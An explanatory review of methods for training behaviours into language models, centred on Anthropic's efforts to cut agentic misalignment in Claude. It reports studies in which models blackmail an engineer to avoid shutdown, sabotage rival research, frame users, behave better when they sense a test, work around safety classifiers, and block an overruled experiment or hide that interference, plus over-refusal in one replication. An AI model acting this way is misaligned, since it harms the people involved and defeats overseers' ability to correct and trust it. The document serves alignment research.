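Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help. Dhoot and colleagues' prompts probably worked because they stated the formula, while here the model had to work out the attitude from the examples.

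SFT reached accuracies between 58% and 97%, and DPO between 85% and 98%. DPO was better in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and attitude. It may have done so well because there were only two possible answers, so nearly all the probability taken from the rejected answer went to the preferred one. DPO did not have this advantage in Dhoot and colleagues' experiment, which used long written answers.

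The change in attitude was much clearer for financial risks than for health, social or ethical ones. Both the training and the main tests used financial gambles, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the difference.

The source of a steering vector matters on this task too. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors built from a model's own risky choices gave much better control than vectors built from pairs of contrasting prompts. But a model that always makes the same choice would provide little to build the first kind of vector from.

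### Broader benchmarks of steering

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods across many behaviors, testing how well each can work a given concept into a model's answers while keeping them fluent and relevant. Prompting did better than changing the model's activations, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

Later work improved on these results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that choosing autoencoder features by their effect on the output nearly tripled their scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features in a different way and came close to the results of fine-tuning. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors on preferences instead of averaging activations, which brought the results much closer to those of prompting. Vectors used to suppress a concept also kept working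 under adversarial prompts that defeated an instruction to avoid the concept.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that prompts work better than the usual steering methods partly because a prompt strongly changes the activations at some tokens and hardly affects others, a pattern those methods don't reproduce. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a small model to imitate the prompt's effect by choosing how strongly to steer at each token. It outperformed other steering methods and compared well with prompting. This approach could suit disclosure, which belongs only at certain points in a conversation, but the developer would first need a prompt that works.

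*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also measured the models without steering, so we can see how each method did when the behavior was almost absent to begin with. The targets ranged from broad traits, such as enthusiasm, to specific words, such as "hooray". GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it showed the target. The table gives averages over three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of target.

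| Method | Broad trait | Specific word or phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Vector from averaged activations | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Trained vector | 3.0 | 1.4 |

For broad traits, the averaged vector and the trained vector both did slightly better than prompting. For specific words, which the models almost never used on their own, the averaged vector had almost no effect and the trained one worked only partly. This could be due to the low starting rate, but it could also be because a vector that acts on every token is poorly suited to producing one particular word.

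### The routes side by side

The table gives a strong result for each method, along with the starting rate in that experiment. The tasks differ greatly, so a higher percentage doesn't mean a better method. The experiments that started closest to zero used partial credit, transfer, documents and prompts, and only the one on transfer was about a form of honesty.

| Route | What it needs | Strong result | Starting rate | Known failure |
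|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a sparse reward | Successes among the model's own samples | 99.9% on a film quotation (Clay and colleagues) | 3.5% | No improvement in models that started at 0.00% |
| RL with partial credit first | A score that differs between failed answers | Nearly 100% on programming puzzles (*RL Grokking Recipe*) | 0 of 12,800 attempts | Never fully solved a harder family of puzzles |
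| Prompting | A model that can do it when asked | Score of 2.7 out of 4 for specific words (Xu and colleagues) | Score of 0.06 | Some models refuse, and the behavior may stop without the prompt |
| Context distillation | A prompt that works | 91% risk-averse choices (Dhoot and colleagues) | 14% | The best student rejected every good gamble in one test |
| Steering vector | Texts with and without the behavior | 39% risk-averse choices (Zhang and colleagues) | 2% | Averaged vectors barely increased the use of specific words |
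| SFT on demonstrations | Good answers from any source | 70% risk-averse choices (Zhang and colleagues) | 2% | Can teach the format instead of the trait |
| DPO | Pairs that differ in the behavior | 52% risk-averse choices (Zhang and colleagues) | 2% | Almost no effect on two Gemma models |
| SFT, then RL | Demonstrations and a reliable reward | About 60% on a number game, up from about 30% with RL alone (Gandhi and colleagues) | Backtracking was rare, but they give no exact rate | RL can remove behaviors that earn no extra reward |
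| Synthetic documents | A written description and thousands of texts | 75% use of invented programming rules (Baines and colleagues) | 0.4% | A few opposing demonstrations removed most of the effect in another experiment |
| Transfer | A related behavior that is easy to train | F1 score of 0.98 for admitting secret objectives (*Spilling the Beans*) | 0 of 800 answers | Little transfer when the admissions contradicted the model's beliefs |

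## What Anthropic reported from training Claude

Anthropic has used prompts, demonstrations, documents, RL and transfer to try to stop Claude from taking unethical actions in staged dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this work. Li and colleagues later tried to reduce the same behavior, called agentic misalignment, in open models. In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic's original 2025 study, *Agentic misalignment*, found such behavior in simulations but no cases of it in real use.

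### What was common and what was rare

The tests are honeypots, which give the model a tempting opportunity to do something wrong. Kutasov and colleagues mainly used three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average and declined in the other 78%, which is 7,800 times the rate of disclosure in the running example. If every scenario had this rate, about 98% of groups of 16 answers would contain both good and bad behavior, so RL would almost always have a contrast to learn from.

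The model declined to misbehave more often than it reasoned carefully about the ethics. Some of its good answers ignored the chance to misbehave. The researchers don't give a rate for careful ethical reasoning, so we can't tell whether it was uncommon or close to absent.

To explain the misbehavior, the researchers point to the alignment training for the Claude 4 models, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. They think Sonnet 4 therefore treated a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as the AI in such a story would. In support of this, the model sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the persona explanation of transfer, in which safety training had improved a character called Claude more than the model's general idea of how AIs behave.

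### Training on near-copies of the test

The researchers first trained directly against the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, sampled responses, and used a judge model to remove responses that took the unethical option. They then ran SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens), which reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

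One likely reason is that the filter removed few answers. SFT on a random sample of a model's own answers has no effect on average, because the model already gives those answers at those rates. Any change has to come from the answers that the filter removes. On 100 similar scenarios in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time. If the rate was the same here, the filter removed only about one answer in nine.

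Choosing responses by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. The researchers think this model, like Claude at the time, was bad at judging how to behave in such situations.

Anthropic had much more success with context distillation, using an instruction in the system prompt. The best instruction was to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them cut misbehavior to about 3%. A larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. Since the filtered responses and the prompted ones all declined to misbehave, the difference in results must come from how they declined. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

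Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, attributes the 3% to rewriting the responses, but according to the full account, the researchers sampled new responses with the added instruction.

Anthropic also tried an instruction that encouraged bad behavior, beginning "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". Training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehavior more when this instruction was kept in the prompt than when it was removed. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the instruction makes good behavior more surprising, so the model learns more from each example.

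### When the user has the dilemma

When a model is trained on near-copies of a test, a good score may show only that it has learned that test. The researchers therefore wrote a difficult-advice dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant has no tools and no goal of its own.

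In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks Claude how far to raise a limit on the grid's automated defenses against cyberattacks. People have to approve any defensive measure that affects more than 10% of the network's capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to choose a number, explains why the operators and executives should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automated system more authority.

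The researchers made the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. Claude invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude revised the prompt to make it more realistic, for example by cutting background that a real user would leave out.
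5. Claude answered the prompt with an added instruction that encouraged responses in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow it more closely.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the training text because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment. Sonnet 4 was also the model being trained, so it learned from its own prompted and revised text instead of a stronger model's. It could already write good ethical advice when given the constitution.

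The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved on the three honeypots after each kind of training.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies, filtered for declining | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, sampled with the best instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
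| Difficult advice, prompts not revised | | 2% |
| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten | | 19% |

Difficult advice matched the larger set of near-copies with 1/28 as many tokens. But the two sets differed in both scenario and processing, because only the advice responses went through the final rewrite. When Claude wrote the responses with an added instruction but no rewrite, the advice data hardly helped. It reduced misbehavior only to 19%, compared with 3% for near-copies, though there was much less of the advice. The rewrite therefore seems essential to the transfer. Testing near-copies with the same rewrite would show how much the change of scenario contributed.

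The rewrite also did more than correct a few bad answers. Most of the unrevised responses were probably acceptable, because giving advice about someone else's dilemma offers little temptation to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model has to learn why an action is right. The result fits that view, but the rewrite may have changed the responses' length, tone and thoroughness as well as their reasoning.

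The two kinds of data differed most in their effect on other behavior. Anthropic also uses an automated audit, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave in many different ways. Training on near-copies did not improve the audit results, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. Like the health conversations in OpenAI's beneficial-trait RL, the advice data improved behavior that it contained no examples of.

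The equivalent for disclosure would be a conversation with a user who has made a mistake. An accountant might ask what to do about an error in a tax return that the client has already filed, and the assistant would explain why the client needs to know. Such conversations are easy to write, even for a model that never volunteers its own errors. But the effect would have to be much larger. Going from 78% to 99% good behavior multiplies the odds by 28, and the same increase in odds would raise disclosure from 0.01% to only 0.3%. The assistant also doesn't have to notice an error of its own to give this advice.

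### Constitutional documents and stories

If the misbehavior came from the model's general idea of AIs, changing that idea should reduce it. The researchers tested this by training a base model on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution. They then trained it on ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation. Adding the stories significantly reduced misbehavior compared with training on the chats alone, even though the stories didn't involve blackmail or resemble the tests.

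A larger corpus added documents about the constitution itself. Blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts worked best, along with open-ended discussions like a student's report on a country's constitution. Some of the documents were neutral about the constitution or critical of it. Training on over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from more than 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested.

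These models started from a worse position than Sonnet 4 because they had received little chat training. Even at a rate of 65%, the model avoided blackmail in about a third of cases, so the documents again strengthened behavior that was already common. Because the starting points differed, we also can't compare the documents with the difficult advice token for token.

In a further experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories about an AI with good "mental health". The narration described how the character set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Misbehavior fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the earlier documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked.

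Anthropic also compared training on documents with training on chats that contained the same information. To make each chat, Claude wrote a question that a document could answer, then lightly reworded the document as the answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented fewer details about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Documents may have worked better because models mostly learn facts from documents during pretraining, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that assistants make things up.

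Across the experimental models, those that recalled more of the constitution also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had partly internalized the text. However, the models trained on different amounts of it, and a larger corpus could improve recall and behavior separately. Baines and colleagues' models quoted their charter and then broke it, which shows that a model can recall such a text without following it.

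Claude models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Training on high-quality answers about values did not close this gap between knowledge and behavior, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Whether the improvement survives RL

RL comes after the documents and demonstrations, so it could undo their effects. The researchers tested this with four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One had trained only on general chats and tool use. The other three had first trained on constitutional documents, then one on the same general data, one on high-quality examples of avoiding harm, and one on answers about the model's own values. All four then went through RL that rewarded avoiding harm.

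The versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned throughout. In a similar run on alignment data without the documents, misbehavior fell only slightly and leveled off early. Kutasov and colleagues therefore describe the documents and RL as reinforcing each other.

This was a fairly easy test, because the reward favored the same behavior as the documents. The results don't show what would happen if RL rewarded behavior that conflicts with the constitution. Baines and colleagues found that even a small share of opposing demonstrations removed most of their documents' effect. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking when the training tasks encourage it.

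### Adding tools that nobody uses

The researchers also changed the RL tasks. In the original tasks, a user makes a harmful request or tries to get around the model's safeguards, usually with no system prompt or a short one. They kept the user's message but added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which were written to present the harmful request as acceptable. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present, so the tasks still didn't look much like the honeypots.

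Mixing the new tasks with the old ones made the honeypot scores improve faster during RL. The researchers call the gain "small but significant" when describing the experiment, but in their introduction they call the reduction in misbehavior substantial. They also added the tools and the system prompts together, so the gain could come from either. To train disclosure, a developer could easily add tool descriptions to some of the training conversations.

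### What a near-perfect score means

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, while Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. The score means less for Haiku 4.5, because it and Sonnet 4.5 are the two released models that were trained on near-copies of the test.

Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts. But its output also often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the original study had found that a model misbehaved less when its output included this. Anthropic's researchers used steering to check how much this mattered. They found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent being tested or reading fiction, then suppressed them one at a time.

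| Test | Sonnet 4 misbehaved | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | about 11% | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | over 40% | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | not given | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved at most 8–9% of the time when its awareness of being tested was suppressed, which is close to Sonnet 4's rate. The researcher Alexa Pan concluded that this awareness seems to make Sonnet 4.5 look better behaved than it is. Most of the suppressed directions, though, gave rates between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten random directions caused no misbehavior, so the effect wasn't simply due to disturbing the model. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4.5 remained far better than Sonnet 4 even with its awareness suppressed. Test awareness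 could therefore explain much of the improvement on the honeypots but little of it on research sabotage.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the near-copies and trained on users' dilemmas instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for this model reports that an early version was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, but that the rate rose to a similar level by the end of training. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a request also taught it to consider that the request might be a test. Training on dilemmas may therefore have a version of the problem it was meant to avoid.

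Suppressing this awareness had less effect on Opus 4.5. Its behavior didn't change on research sabotage or on framing a user for a crime, and blackmail increased slightly. Even so, Anthropic no longer treats the agentic misalignment tests as its main evidence about this risk, because models recognize them so often. The broader audit is therefore better evidence of improvement than the perfect scores. In that audit, Opus 4.5 scored over 60% better than Claude Opus 4.1 on misaligned behavior and raised the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of conversations.

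In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this later model can often tell evaluations from real use even when it doesn't say so. Counting how often a model mentions a test would therefore underestimate how often it recognizes one.

### What the production models can't show

Since Opus 4.5, Anthropic has trained every production model with a combination of constitutional documents, high-quality answers to difficult questions, and varied RL tasks. It also improved its other training data and rewards over the same period. The released models behaved better as these changes were made, but their improvement doesn't show how much any one ingredient contributed. The evidence for individual ingredients comes from separate experiments, mostly on Sonnet- and Haiku-class models. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at other sizes.

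Outsiders can't rerun the experiments exactly either. The researchers published the six steps, several prompts and a sample conversation, but the models and most of the data are internal to Anthropic. The researchers also don't know why training on documents taught the models the constitution better than training on chats did, or why RL improved the models' recall of it without improving their open-ended answers.

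### A partial replication in small open models

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) rebuilt part of the method for open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents, a mix of difficult-advice conversations and stories about a well-behaved AI. It also wrote a control set of the same size by nearly the same process, based on a handbook that covered careful work and had no ethical content. Anthropic's experiments had no such control.

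They trained an adapter on each set. Neither set contained harmful requests or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the adapters on attacks that build up over several turns. In their main model, Qwen3.5-4B, the constitutional adapter raised the share of attacks that failed by about 15 percentage points. On single-turn attacks, the control adapter made the model easier to break. The ethical content must therefore have mattered, since well-written text from a strong model was not enough by itself.

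Subtracting the control adapter from the constitutional one removes what they have in common, such as style and format. This version gained about 30 points against the multi-turn attacks. In tests like Anthropic's, where the model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown, both versions almost eliminated leaking. A system prompt that summarized the constitution reduced leaking less and had no significant effect on a broader set of misalignment tests.

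The adapters also reduced performance on coding and tool use, and the subtracted version refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests designed to test for over-caution. In the three other model families, the benefits were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

This experiment supports Anthropic's finding that advice and stories can improve behavior in very different situations. It doesn't show which of the two was responsible, because each adapter was trained on both. It also isn't fully independent, since Lowet was in Anthropic's fellows program and Claude models wrote the data and graded most of the tests. Lowet and Kurzeja used single-turn attacks that succeeded at least 10% of the time, so the original model may already have resisted most of them. The experiment therefore adds evidence about strengthening an existing behavior rather than creating a new one.

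### Later Claude models

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results of any Anthropic model on the automated audit. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for two later models, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 also showed signs of misalignment when trying to finish a task, such as working around safety classifiers.

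Researchers found other failures when they searched beyond the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models as research agents in a simulated AI company. The agent's team was about to remove the internal representations a model uses to report on itself. The agent had objected on ethical grounds, and its managers had overruled it. Five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 39 of 100 runs. The rate ranged from 2 in 20 for Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Opus 4.6.

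In all 39 cases, the Claude model overrode the people in charge but told the team what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs. These rates don't measure how often models would interfere in ordinary use, because the researchers developed the scenario by looking for failures, particularly in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they show that a model can score perfectly on the blackmail test and still take unauthorized action when it has an ethical objection.
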